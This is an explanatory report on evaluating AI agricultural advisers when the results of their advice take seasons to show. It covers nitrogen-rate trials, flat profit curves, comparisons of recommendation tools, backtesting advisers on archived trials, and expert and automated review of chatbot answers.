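# Overseeing AI recommendations when outcomes take seasons or years to observe: lessons from agronomy

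## Why a harvest is slow and unreliable evidence about advice

Agronomy is the applied science of growing field crops, and much of it reaches farmers as advice about how much fertiliser to spread, which seed to buy, what to spray and when to sow. The advice comes from dealers, private agronomists and public extension services, which send advisers into the field. These advisers are scarce, with one for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers in most countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Developers have built AI systems to fill the gap, and tens of millions of farmers now receive advice or forecasts from them. Whoever runs such a system needs to know whether its advice is right. The harvest is a poor test because it comes months after the advice and is shaped by many other things.

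### One nitrogen rate, from sowing to harvest

In an invented example, an adviser recommends 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare for a maize field in the US Midwest that grew soybean the year before. The farmer usually applies 190 kg. (The figures for yield variation below are real.) Maize draws part of its nitrogen from the soil, where microbes release it from organic matter at a pace that depends on warmth and moisture. Fertiliser has to supply the rest, and nobody knows at sowing how much that will be.

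The weather then affects how much nitrogen the crop can use. Heavy rain in early summer washes nitrate below the roots, and in waterlogged soil bacteria turn it into gas. A dry July can limit growth so much that the crop cannot use the nitrogen it has. Insects or leaf disease may reduce the yield, and some seed varieties withstand all this better than others. *A Systems Modeling Approach to Forecast Corn Economic Optimum Nitrogen Rate* groups these influences under variety, environment and management (such as tillage or fertiliser timing). They also interact, so the yield at any given nitrogen rate depends on the whole combination.

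Farmers alter the advice as well. In the wheat trials of *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026), a machine-learning model set at sowing how much nitrogen to apply and when. When saturated soils kept machinery off the land in February, growers merged or postponed doses but kept to the seasonal total. Other farmers never act on the advice. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 800 users of AI advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Of those who had not applied what they heard, half said they could not get the inputs or could not afford to act. A bad harvest on a farm that did not apply the advice is no evidence that the advice was agronomically wrong.

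### What it takes to judge the rate

In October the combine harvester records a yield of 12.4 tonnes per hectare. That yield is the ground truth, the observed result that someone finally uses to judge the recommendation. Other measures could also serve as ground truth, since the farmer may care more about profit and the local water utility about nitrate lost to water. The recommended 150 kg can do well on one measure and badly on another.

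Whichever measure one picks, 12.4 tonnes means little without a comparison to what this field would have yielded in the same season with 190 kg. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, because the field received 150 kg, so it has to be estimated from other evidence.

The nearest substitute is the field's previous maize crop, grown at 190 kg. But the weather was different then, and maize yields depend heavily on the weather. *Modeling Long-Term Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Rate and Crop Rotation* analyses a long-term trial in which maize grown after soybean averaged 12.9 tonnes per hectare at the highest nitrogen rate. The standard deviation between years was about 13% of that mean, or 1.7 tonnes. For maize grown after maize, it was about 18% of the mean.

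Suppose the lower rate really does reduce the yield by half a tonne per hectare, about 4% of the crop. To detect that loss, the farmer needs a rule for when to call a difference real. Researchers usually accept a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that when no difference exists, a trial still reports one 5% of the time. If seasons vary independently, the difference in yield between two seasons has a standard deviation of about 2.35 tonnes per hectare. To meet the 5% standard, the farmer should ignore any change smaller than 1.96 times that, or 4.6 tonnes, which is more than a third of the crop.

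Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. For a loss of half a tonne, this comparison of two seasons has a power of about 5.5%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. In over a quarter of those detections, the harmful rate would appear to be the better one. Trials commonly aim for a power of 80%, which requires roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² seasons at each rate, where s is the standard deviation between seasons and d is the effect. With s at 1.66 tonnes and d at 0.5, that is about 170 seasons at each rate.

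Comparing the crop with that of a neighbour who kept to 190 kg in the same season removes most of the effect of weather. But it introduces confounding, where something such as better soil or a keener farmer affects both who follows the advice and how well the crop does. Early users of a new adviser may own better land or watch their crops more closely, and would have out-yielded their neighbours anyway. Any estimate of the benefits of farm advice that rests on such comparisons is open to this doubt. The World Bank credits Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp tool for nutrient advice from the company iSDA, with yields 1.6 times higher and profits up to 4.7 times higher. Advice could produce gains that large where a farmer starts from almost no fertiliser, but the ratios alone can't rule out that some or all of the gains came from more ambitious farmers signing up in a year of good rain.

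Splitting the field is better. With 150 kg on one half and 190 on the other, the season, the farmer and the seed are the same, but the soil may still differ, since one half may be lower and wetter. Repeating both rates across many alternating plots helps with this. Each independent repetition of a treatment is called a replicate, and with enough replicates the wet patches and the good patches average out. But replicates in one field can't show how a rate would do in other weather or on other soils. However many there are, they amount to a single site-year, which is one location in one growing season and the basic unit of evidence in multi-site crop trials. A rate that does better in a wet year may do worse in a dry one. It is still an open question how widely a result applies, and *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*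 (2026) examines whether one recommendation can serve the whole Midwest or must vary by region.

The wheat trials show that even a proper comparison can be hard to interpret. Across five sites in the 2024–25 season, yields under the model's nitrogen plan did not differ significantly from yields under the agronomists' usual practice. The model may be as good as an agronomist, or five site-years may have had too little power to detect a modest difference. The two plans may also have differed in quality in a way that grain yield could not show. At one site, yield levelled off above roughly 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so any two rates above that would have produced about the same grain, but the higher one would have wasted more fertiliser. Flat payoffs like this are common with nitrogen, and they make the best rate itself hard to determine. *Environmental and societal costs of maize production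 decrease by addressing the uncertainty* puts the average uncertainty in maize's economically optimum nitrogen rate (the rate at which the last kilogram applied just pays for itself) at 81 kg per hectare, about twice the 40 kg disagreement between the adviser and the farmer in the example.

### How long different errors take to show

The harm from bad advice can show within days or take a decade, and nitrogen falls in between. How much the delay matters depends largely on whether the farmer can see the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

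| Bad advice | Time until harm shows | Can the farmer see it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong herbicide or dose | Days to a few weeks | Yes: scorched, bleached or twisted leaves | Mild injury often grows out; a dead crop needs resowing, if the season allows |
| Wrong sowing date | Weeks to one season | Partly: failed seedlings are plain, a lower yield potential is not | Only by resowing |
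| Wrong nitrogen rate | One season | A severe shortage yellows the lower leaves; a mild shortage or an excess leaves little to see | A shortage, by a top-up while the crop is young; nitrogen lost to water or air is gone |
| Less phosphorus than the crop removes | Several years | Only through a soil test, until yields fall | Yes, with fertiliser, at a cost |
| Acidifying fertiliser without lime | Several years | Only through a soil test, until growth suffers | Lime corrects the topsoil slowly; acid subsoil is much harder to treat |
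| The same type of herbicide year after year | Several years | Not until surviving weeds are common | Hardly: resistant seed stays in the soil |
| Excess nitrogen above an aquifer | Years to decades | No; it takes water tests | Only slowly, after nitrogen losses fall |

Errors that show up quickly can do the most damage to a farmer, since a wrong herbicide can kill a whole crop. But a farmer who finds scorched leaves three days after spraying knows what to blame, and a complaint can reach the operator before many others have sprayed. A sowing date that reduced the yield by 5% produces no complaint, because the farmer has no second field sown on the right date for comparison.

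When bad advice is slowest to cause harm, early harvests can make it look good. An adviser that recommends no phosphorus on a well-stocked soil saves the farmer money in the first year without reducing yield, because the crop uses the soil's reserve. The second year may look just as good. Anyone who scored the advice on annual profit would record an improvement each season until the reserve ran low, and a system that learned from those scores would recommend even less phosphorus. Similarly, repeated use of one cheap and effective herbicide keeps fields clean for several years while the few resistant weeds multiply. Other harms may never appear in the farmer's own accounts, such as nitrate in groundwater, which affects whoever drinks from the well.

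### The AI advisers now in use

The simplest kind is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. It answers from what its language model learned in training, often with the help of a web search. McKinsey's *Global Farmer Insights* surveyed 5,500 farmers around the world between April and July 2026 and found that 17% used generative AI for farm tasks. Only 6% named it as a trusted source for decisions, while 56% counted agronomists among their top influences. Use was much higher in a survey by the marketing firm MorganMyers and the researcher Ag Access. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that 48% of farmers and ranchers in that survey used such tools at least weekly, but only 24% fully or somewhat trusted the recommendations for their own farms.

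In other systems, the language model draws on a library of documents that experts have checked, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Collis and colleagues describe how such a system handles one question. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant, because the rains are late. Software transcribes the speech and translates it into English. A classifier marks the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and the system fetches a forecast. The language model finds the relevant planting calendar in the library, combines it with the forecast and writes an answer, which other models translate and read aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking. Retrieval lets people trace an answer to its source, but it doesn't guarantee that the planting calendar suits this farm in this year's weather.

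Services of this kind have grown fast. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) described a retrieval system from the non-profit Digital Green that had then reached 15,000 farmers. By February 2026 it had over a million users in five countries, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports a million in India alone. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot for farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra, searches research institutes and government sources and shows where each answer came from. It passed 3 million downloads within months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

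A third family of tools mainly does calculations rather than answering questions in conversation. Crop models simulate growth, soil water and nitrogen from weather data, so a user can test several fertiliser rates before choosing one. Sensors on tractors or satellites measure the colour of the crop, and software uses the readings to work out a dose. Virtual Agronomist, which bases its nutrient plans partly on soil fertility data, covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. Forecasts reach the most farmers. In 2025 the Indian government texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, and its Press Information Bureau says that between 31% and 52% of those surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation in response. By August 2026, AI-based weather advisories had reached 52.8 million farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers,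 but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

These counts of downloads, users, plots and messages don't measure whether crops did better. India's junior agriculture minister told parliament that month that the government had made no specific assessment of AI's effect on the sector as a whole. The services in Kenya and Bihar scored well on user satisfaction, but Collis and colleagues leave their effect on yields to evaluations then in preparation. Developers test the language models behind the chatbots mostly for technical accuracy, which Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, considers only a fraction of what makes farm advice succeed. Digital Green's system also collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers, but this immediate rating records what the farmer thought before seeing how the advice worked in the field.

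The delay matters more when one system advises many farmers. Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's national advisory platform, opened in February 2026, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. By mid-August it had served just over 300,000 farmers and handled 7.2 million queries, or around 40,000 a day. Maize takes about four months from sowing to harvest, so at that pace the platform would answer nearly 5 million more queries before anyone harvested the first field sown on its advice. Many of those queries concern market prices or subsidies, but a faulty rule about fertiliser or sowing would have reached everyone who asked in the meantime. Human extension agents also make mistakes, but each agent's mistakes stay within one district, and the agent in the next district may make different ones.

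These problems also arise outside farming. A bank that scores applicants for thirty-year mortgages, or a clinic that prescribes drugs to prevent strokes, makes thousands more decisions before the first results come in, and never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Agronomists have an advantage because they can divide a field and try two rates side by side under the same rain.

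## Finding out what the right advice would have been

Comparing two rates shows which did better, but not whether a third would have beaten both. Agronomists deal with this by running response trials, which apply many rates of an input at one site. Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) used 49 of these trials in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*. Eight universities and the seed company Corteva ran the trials to a common protocol across the US Midwest from 2014 to 2016. At each site, researchers marked out plots about 3 metres wide and 15 metres long and applied one of eight nitrogen rates to each, from 0 to 315 kg per hectare in steps of 45. Some plots received all their nitrogen at planting, and others received most of it when the maize had about nine leaves. The researchers used four plots for each combination of rate and timing, for a total of 64 per site and over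 3,000 across all sites.

After harvest, the researchers fitted a curve to the yields at each site. The curve estimates what that field would have yielded that season at any rate an adviser might recommend within the trial's range, including rates that no plot received. The adviser's 150 kg and the farmer's 190 kg in the earlier example both fall between the trial's steps, but anyone could use such a curve to estimate the difference in yield between them.

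Farm records can't show what the right advice would have been, because each field received only one nitrogen rate. Precision Conservation Management's *Farmers who applied less nitrogen made $65 more per acre in 2025* draws on 11 years of field records, and the lower rates may well have caused the higher profits. But according to the article, some farmers have a low-cost mindset. They probably spend less on machinery and seed too, which could also explain the higher profits.

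The best fertiliser rate varies far more than most advice does. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* cites measurements from six commercial wheat fields in England, where the national fertiliser guide recommended 190 to 210 kg per hectare but the measured optima ranged from 10 to 322 kg. A farmer who followed the guide on the field with the 10 kg optimum would have recorded a normal crop grown with about 200 kg, and the record would not have shown that the crop needed almost none. The best rate also changes from year to year. In Iowa trials, the average optimum was 220 kg per hectare in 2023, 253 in 2024 and 192 in 2025, according to Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026), which suggests that a warm, wet midsummer in 2025 released more nitrogen from the soil.

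Response trials used to need a research farm and a crew. In Iowa, farmers now run them with their own variable-rate machinery, which changes the dose as it crosses the field. Iowa State University reports over 1,400 such trials since 2022 and says each costs 90% less than one on a research farm.

### From a yield curve to the best rate

Suppose a response trial gives the following curve (the numbers are invented), where N is the nitrogen rate and Y the grain yield, both in kg per hectare:

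Y = 6000 + 50N − 0.125N²

The field yields 6 tonnes with no fertiliser. The first kilogram of nitrogen adds about 50 kg of grain, and each further kilogram adds a little less. After N kg of nitrogen, the next kilogram adds 50 − 0.25N kg of grain, so at 200 kg another kilogram adds nothing.

Grain sells for $0.16 per kg and nitrogen costs $1 per kg, so a kilogram of nitrogen has to add 6.25 kg of grain to pay for itself. Setting 50 − 0.25N equal to 6.25 gives N = 175, the economically optimum nitrogen rate (EONR). The EONR depends on prices as well as on the crop, and would fall to 150 if the price of nitrogen doubled.

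| Nitrogen rate (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Grain income minus nitrogen cost ($/ha) | Loss against the EONR ($/ha) | Nitrogen above the EONR (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 960.00 | 612.50 | 0 |
| 125 | 10,297 | 1,522.50 | 50.00 | 0 |
| 175 | 10,922 | 1,572.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 11,000 | 1,560.00 | 12.50 | 25 |
| 225 | 10,922 | 1,522.50 | 50.00 | 50 |

Recommending 225 kg of nitrogen instead of 175 kg costs the farmer $50 per hectare, about 3% of the margin, and leaves 50 kg more nitrogen on the land without changing the yield. Recommending 125 kg also costs the farmer $50, but it lowers the yield by 625 kg, or about 6%. A farmer who leaves a comparison strip and looks only at yield can therefore notice a recommendation that was too low, but not one that was too high.

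If farmers complain about poor yields and the operator corrects the advice after complaints, nearly all the corrections will be increases, which pushes the advice upward. A system that learns from yields has the same bias even without complaints, because profit peaks at 175 kg but yield keeps rising until 200 kg.

When farmers test whether they apply too much nitrogen, some find that they do. Practical Farmers of Iowa reports on 27 trials from 2025 in which farmers compared their usual rate with a reduced one. The reduced rate potentially saved money in 19 of them. These farmers had chosen to take part, and most had used soil-health practices for at least five years, so the proportion may differ on other farms.

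A farmer who doesn't know the EONR still has a sound financial reason to aim somewhat above the best guess, because on many real fields yield levels off at high rates instead of falling. If the invented curve stayed flat at 11,000 kg beyond its peak, applying 100 kg too much would cost $87.50 per hectare, while applying 100 kg too little would cost $200. An operator who finds that farmers routinely exceed the advice should check whether they are guarding against applying too little before treating it as a mistake.

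### How much precision is worth

On the invented curve, the loss in dollars per hectare is 0.02 times the square of the error in kilograms per hectare. An error of 10 kg costs $2, 50 kg costs $50 and 100 kg costs $200. Any rate between about 112 and 238 kg gives at least 95% of the maximum margin. Profit curves are usually flat near the peak like this, because an extra unit of input there costs about as much as it earns.

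*Thinking like an economist 24*, from David Pannell's Pannell Discussions, describes a real case of farmers spreading lime on acid soils in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the maximum profit. Agricultural economists had argued about such flat payoffs in 1975, after a researcher named Jardine showed profit curves for fertiliser to agronomists, who reacted with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror". Pannell found little discussion of the subject in journals over the next 30 years. *Flat Earth Economics* (Pannell, 2006) concluded that farmers often have a wide margin for error, and that information for refining a decision is often worth little. The benefits of machinery that varies the rate within a field are often low too.

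If that is right, much of the effort to make AI advice more exact is of no use to the farmer. But whether a loss is "within 5%" depends on what it is compared with. The $50 loss in the example is 3% of the margin over nitrogen cost, but 8% of what the nitrogen added. If seed, machinery, land and other costs came to $1,400 per hectare, the farmer's profit at the EONR would be $172.50 per hectare, and the $50 loss would be 29% of that.

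Farquharson makes a different objection in *Production response and input demand in decision making*. Profit is flat near the peak, but the return on the next kilogram of fertiliser changes steeply and varies with the season. Farquharson simulated wheat at Gunnedah in New South Wales under 90 years of recorded weather. With 75 kg of nitrogen already in the soil and medium soil moisture, one more kilogram, costing $1, earned $2.50 in a very poor season, $4.60 in an average one and $7.10 in a very good one. A grower who wanted the last kilogram to earn at least twice its cost should add about 25 kg in an average season and 60 kg in a very good one, so information about the season can more than double the dose the grower chooses.

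Pannell and Farquharson are describing the same kind of curve. At 125 kg on the invented curve, the next kilogram returns $3 for every $1 spent, yet increasing the rate to 175 kg gains only $50. A high return on the next kilogram shows which way to change the rate, but the total gain is small unless the present rate is far from the best one. An adviser therefore adds little value by refining a recommendation from 170 to 175 kg, but can add a great deal by recognising a field like the English one that needed 10 kg, or one that needed 322 kg.

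Grain quality can also put a step in the profit curve, because milling wheat typically needs 13% protein and a grower who just misses it may lose revenue on the whole crop. In the *Grower-in-the-loop* trials, where yields did not differ significantly, the machine-learning plan saved 123 kg of nitrogen per hectare at one site. But grain protein was lower under the model's plan at all five sites, significantly so at four. The plan did not push any crop below the 13% threshold, but a profit curve that leaves out protein would not have predicted the loss if it had.

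Pollution costs also keep rising with the nitrogen rate near the farmer's optimum. In the example, the crop yields no more grain at 225 kg than at 175 kg, so most of the extra 50 kg stays in the soil or escapes. Ransom and colleagues value nitrate at $2.75 per kg of nitrogen, the average cost of preventing its loss with measures such as cover crops. If all 50 kg eventually escaped as nitrate, the damage would be $137.50 per hectare, nearly three times what the error cost the farmer.

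Flat payoffs do make this pollution cheap to reduce. Pannell Discussions' *The economics of nitrogen in agriculture* points out that a moderate cut below the most profitable rate costs a farmer little. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, estimated this cost for English wheat by applying, at ordinary prices, the rate that would be best if nitrogen cost 60% more relative to grain. The typical loss was about £8 per hectare, and greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 246 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare, at a cost of £32 per tonne avoided.

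### How 31 nitrogen tools compared with the trials

Ransom and colleagues used the 49 site-years to test 31 publicly available tools for choosing a nitrogen rate, counting a method as two tools if it gave one rate for planting and another for a split application. Yield-goal tools multiply the expected yield by a fixed amount of nitrogen per tonne, and many growers still use them although most of the region's public universities have dropped them. Soil tests measure nitrate before planting or in late spring and lower the rate where there is already plenty. The Maximum Return to Nitrogen calculator pools past response trials from a region and calculates the most profitable rate at given prices. Maize-N is a crop model, and canopy sensors work from leaf colour. The comparison also included each farmer's or research station's usual rate.

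The EONR ranged from 0 to 315 kg per hectare, the full range tested in the trials. Three sites did not respond to nitrogen. Five needed more than 300 kg, probably because heavy rain had removed much of the nitrogen already there.

Only 10 of the 31 tools recommended higher rates where the economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) was higher, even by a lenient statistical test. The best of them, Iowa's late-spring nitrate test, explained 20% of the variation in EONR between sites (r² = 0.20). Six of the 10 passed the statistical test in only one of the three years. Most yield-goal tools recommended higher rates where the crop needed less.

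| Tool | r² with EONR | Average error (kg/ha) | Root mean square error (kg/ha) | Sites within 30 kg of EONR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yield goal, at planting | 0.13, wrong direction | +58 | 117 | 14% |
| Usual rate, at planting | No significant link | +24 | 88 | 31% |
| Maximum Return to Nitrogen, at planting | No significant link | +16 | 77 | 39% |
| Maize-N, at planting | No significant link | −70 | 126 | 18% |
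| Wisconsin pre-plant nitrate test | 0.16 | −5 | 71 | 34% |
| Iowa late-spring nitrate test, no nitrogen at planting | 0.20 | −26 | 70 | 37% |
| Canopy sensor, split application | No significant link | −7 | 83 | 44% |

The root mean square error measures the typical size of errors, giving extra weight to large ones. The canopy sensor came within 30 kg of the EONR more often than any other tool, yet its recommendations had no relationship with the EONR across sites. The Maximum Return to Nitrogen calculator also did well, even though its recommendations had no such relationship. This can happen when a tool always recommends a rate near the regional average, because many fields have an EONR near that average.

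Recommending the trials' average EONR at every site would have given a root mean square error equal to the standard deviation of the EONR, which was 83 kg for nitrogen at planting and 70 kg for split applications. Most of the tools used information about the field, but only three of the 13 at-planting tools clearly did better than the average rate, and none of the 18 split-application tools did. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the average until the trials are finished, and some tools could be used at only some of the sites.

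The differences in profit were much less clear. Nearly all the tools returned between $50 and $154 per hectare less than the EONR would have, and Ransom and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among them. The exception was Maize-N, which returned $269 less. Part of each gap is the cost of spreading fertiliser and testing soil, which the researchers charged to the tools but not to the EONR, so even a tool that always recommended the EONR would have shown a loss.

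This result fits Pannell's argument, but it doesn't prove that the tools are equally good, because some real differences could have gone undetected. The gap between $50 and $154 per hectare would be worth over $40,000 a year to a farm with 400 hectares of maize. Suppose the difference in profit between two tools varies from site to site with a standard deviation of $100 per hectare (an invented but plausible figure). The average difference would then have to be about $40 per hectare for a test on 49 site-years to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and larger still when many tools are compared at once.

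The tools did differ once environmental costs were counted, which a ranking by profit alone would have missed. Their averages ranged from $185 per hectare worse than the EONR to $54 better when nitrogen losses were priced at $2.75 per kg, and the yield-goal tools did worst.

### Attempts to improve the tools

The same group then tried to correct the tools with soil and weather data. In *Improving publicly available corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues calculated how far each of 21 tools had missed the EONR at each site, then fitted statistical models to predict the miss from measurements such as soil carbon and the evenness of rainfall. They subtracted the predicted miss from each tool's recommendation to get the corrected rate. The best r² rose from 0.24 to 0.57, and the best corrected tool came within 30 kg of the EONR at 55% of sites. The researchers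 appear to have tested the corrections on the same 49 site-years they used to fit them, so these scores probably overstate how well the corrected tools would do on new fields.

Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2023), in *Combining corn N recommendation tools*, blended two or three tools into one recommendation and reached an r² of 0.46. The yield goal was useful in the blend because it was wrong in a consistent direction, so the combined tool recommended less where the yield goal recommended more. The paper also lists other attempts that used the same trials, the best of which reached an r² of 0.78 by grouping fields by soil type and drainage before correcting the tools. Several methods that did well within a single state did worse across a wider region.

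Predicting the economically optimal nitrogen rate more accurately brought little extra profit. The blended tools lost about as much profit as most of the single tools, with few significant differences. This is partly because profit changes little near the optimal rate, so cutting the error from 60 kg to 40 kg saves a modest sum. The cost of running several soil tests and sensors also uses up some of the gain.

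Iowa has since replaced the Maximum Return to Nitrogen calculator with a tool called N-FACT, according to the Iowa Soybean Association. N-FACT combines the state's new on-farm trials with a crop simulation model. It gives a range of probable optimum rates, according to Iowa Corn's *2025 February Stewardship Advocate* (2025). A range shows the uncertainty better than a single number when the EONR is this hard to predict.

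### Scoring an AI adviser on archived trials

An operator can put an AI adviser through the same test without planting anything. Written exams are a poor substitute. AI Agribench, a set of agronomy questions, reports that over half of the systems on its leaderboard score above 90% for accuracy, and it warns that decisions based on data may prove harder. A model can know what an EONR is and still recommend the wrong rate for a field. The test on archived trials goes as follows:

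1. Collect response trials and fit a yield curve to each.
2. Give the adviser what a farmer would have known on the day of the decision, such as the location, soil tests, previous crop, prices and weather so far. Hide the yields and the rest of the season's weather.
3. Ask for a nitrogen rate in kg per hectare. Ask several times, since a language model may give a different answer each time.
4. Read the yield at that rate off the curve, and calculate the rate error, the profit loss and the excess nitrogen.
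5. Score some simple alternatives on the same trials, including the official guide and the region's average rate.

*Delta yield predicts nitrogen fertilizer requirements for corn in US production systems* used 486 of 732 trials, keeping those whose yield curves rose and then levelled off. This suited its purpose of predicting the nitrogen needed to reach the plateau. But an operator who filtered an archive this way could lose the fields that didn't respond to nitrogen, where the right recommendation is no nitrogen and a careless adviser does the most harm.

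The three scores in step 4 have to stay separate because an adviser can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose an adviser recommends 225 kg on one field and 125 kg on another, and the EONR on both is 175 kg. The average rate error is zero, but the average profit loss is $50 per hectare. The average excess is 25 kg, because the shortage on the second field does not remove the surplus from the first. An adviser that recommended 225 kg on both fields would have the same profit loss and twice the excess.

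Rate error is the least reliable of the three. Wang and Yang tested it on 892 yield curves from two long-running English wheat experiments, Broadbalk and Woburn. Each curve was based on yields at only three nitrogen rates, and leaving out a single observation typically moved the apparent best rate by 23 kg. Even a perfect adviser would therefore fail a rule that advice must fall within 20 kg of the EONR. The rule would also penalize harmless disagreement, because a 20 kg error typically lost only 23 kg of grain per hectare.

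Scoring the adviser on how well it predicts yield is worse still. The EONR depends on the slope of the yield curve, not its height, so a model that overestimates every yield on the invented curve by a tonne still recommends 175 kg. Across the six machine-learning models that Wang and Yang trained, accuracy in predicting yield was almost unrelated to how profitable the advice was. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*, which uses the Midwest trials, reports that the rule built on its best yield model gave worse recommendations than a single fixed rate for the whole region.

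The alternatives in step 5 provide a basis for judging the results. At normal prices, following any of Wang and Yang's six models lost more profit than following the official UK guide. Using the models to make small corrections to the guide typically did about as well as the guide alone, and reduced the number of large losses from 42 to 37. An average or median alone would hide those large losses. The guide's typical loss was around £12 per hectare, but its worst tenth of cases lost between £275 and £970, depending on prices.

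Hiding the outcome is harder than it seems. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations* compared several rules by how far each one's yield fell short of the best plot in the same block of a trial. When the researchers built and scored the rules on the same data, their own rule beat the single fixed rate by 4.7 bushels per acre, or about 300 kg per hectare. When they built the rules on three blocks of each trial and scored them on the fourth, the lead shrank to 0.3 bushels per acre, or about 20 kg per hectare. The new rule still used about 65 kg per hectare less nitrogen for the same yield, an advantage that a yield score doesn't measure.

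The fourth block also shows why the test should use a fitted curve rather than the best plot. A rule that chose the best treatment from the other three blocks of the same field in the same season still fell 19.5 bushels short of the best plot in the fourth, so it did no better than the fixed rate. With up to 16 treatments in a block, the top plot's yield is usually partly due to luck, which no adviser can predict. A curve fitted to all the plots averages out much of that luck.

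Even a held-out block shares its weather with the others, so holding out whole seasons, as Wang and Yang did, is a stricter test. For a language model, the safest choice is seasons after its training data ends. The Midwest trial data are published, the Broadbalk and Woburn yields are open to anyone, and Iowa State University lets users look up optimum rates by location and year, so the training data may include the answers. Even if it doesn't, it may include news reports that a season was unusually wet or dry, which no farmer knew at planting. Removing the year from the question helps only a little if the model can infer it from the location, prices and spring weather. The operator should also block web search during the test and check that the adviser's document library doesn't contain the results.

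Recent trials are also better because the optimal nitrogen rate changes over time. The EONR for US maize has risen by 2.7 kg per hectare a year over the past three decades, according to Science Societies' *Nitrogen application for optimized corn yield in the USA*. At that pace, the optimum from a 20-year-old trial would be more than 50 kg per hectare too low for today's crop, and an adviser that gave good current advice would seem to recommend too much.

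A new model has few seasons of trials after its cut-off, perhaps only one. Hundreds of trials from one summer in one state sample soils well but weather very poorly. An adviser that recommended 250 kg per hectare to every farmer in Iowa would have been almost exactly right on average in 2024, but 58 kg too high in 2025.

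## Checking advice before harvest with experts and automated judges

Researchers can score a recommended nitrogen rate against archived trials, but farmers also ask which fungicide to spray, whether two products can be mixed in one tank, or why the lower leaves are yellow. Few of those questions have a yield curve to check the answer against. An agronomist or an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another model's answers) can still assess the answer on the day the farmer receives it, months before harvest. Both compare the advice with existing knowledge about crops, so any mistakes in that knowledge carry over into their grades.

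### What a reviewer can see on the day

Before the maize in the earlier example comes up, a reviewer can check whether the adviser read the soil test correctly, allowed for the previous year's soybean and got its arithmetic right, but can't know how much rain will fall in June. If a wet June washes the nitrogen away, 150 kg may turn out too low even though it was the best recommendation anyone could have made at sowing. Another adviser might mistake pounds for kilograms and by chance recommend the rate that suited the season. Reviewers can tell good advice from luck by judging the reasoning, but not from a single harvest. However, careful reasoning from a false rule still leads to the wrong rate, and results are needed to show that the rule is false.

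Factual errors are the easiest to catch. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists put 24 questions to four chatbots. When asked whether the herbicide metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed, DeepSeek recommended it as an alternative mode of action. But the two herbicides disrupt the same process in photosynthesis, and some atrazine-resistant weeds can survive both. The best chatbot scored 60%.

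The chatbots did worst on questions about herbicide labels, which set out the legal uses and doses. The three general chatbots scored between 19% and 33%, and ExtensionBot, which draws on university extension material, scored 43%. Many answers were incomplete rather than false. For example, all four correctly answered that clethodim can control grasses in alfalfa, but none directed the farmer to the label. The article is undated, and the chatbots have probably improved since it was written. Labels remain difficult, though, because old versions stay online and only the one on the container applies.

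Models can get doses wrong even when they have the right document. In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built a Bengali test from 284 government publications and compared the chemicals and doses in each model's answers with the source. When they supplied the correct passage, 4% to 7% of answers still contained chemical advice that the passage did not support.

Sometimes a model should respond with a question. A farmer may describe spots on leaves without naming the crop, or ask how much fertiliser to use without saying what grew in the field before, which affects the best rate. KrishokChat includes queries like these, and a model passes by asking for the missing fact that would most improve the advice. A model should refuse other queries. When Reza and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on their examples, its factual answers improved but it refused fewer unsafe requests.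 An operator who improves a model in one respect therefore needs to repeat the other checks.

### Writing the questions and the answer key

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green tests answers for farmers in Bihar. The team grouped real queries by similarity and prioritized the 20% of query types that made up 70% of the volume. Such a sample can miss rare questions, so the team also picked unfamiliar topics and queries on which the model had low confidence.

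When farmers phone in, the sample should include the recordings. Collis and colleagues describe how software turned a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" into a word for mosquitoes, so the system searched for the wrong subject. A test that starts from typed English questions would not reveal this error. Kpodo recommends evaluating the whole system as well as the model, because confusing buttons can keep farmers from getting good advice.

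Experts then write the reference answers. A long answer can be partly right, so Digital Green splits each one into single facts. An instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, becomes four facts: the amount, the number of doses and the timing of each dose. Software splits the model's answer the same way and matches the two lists. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's.

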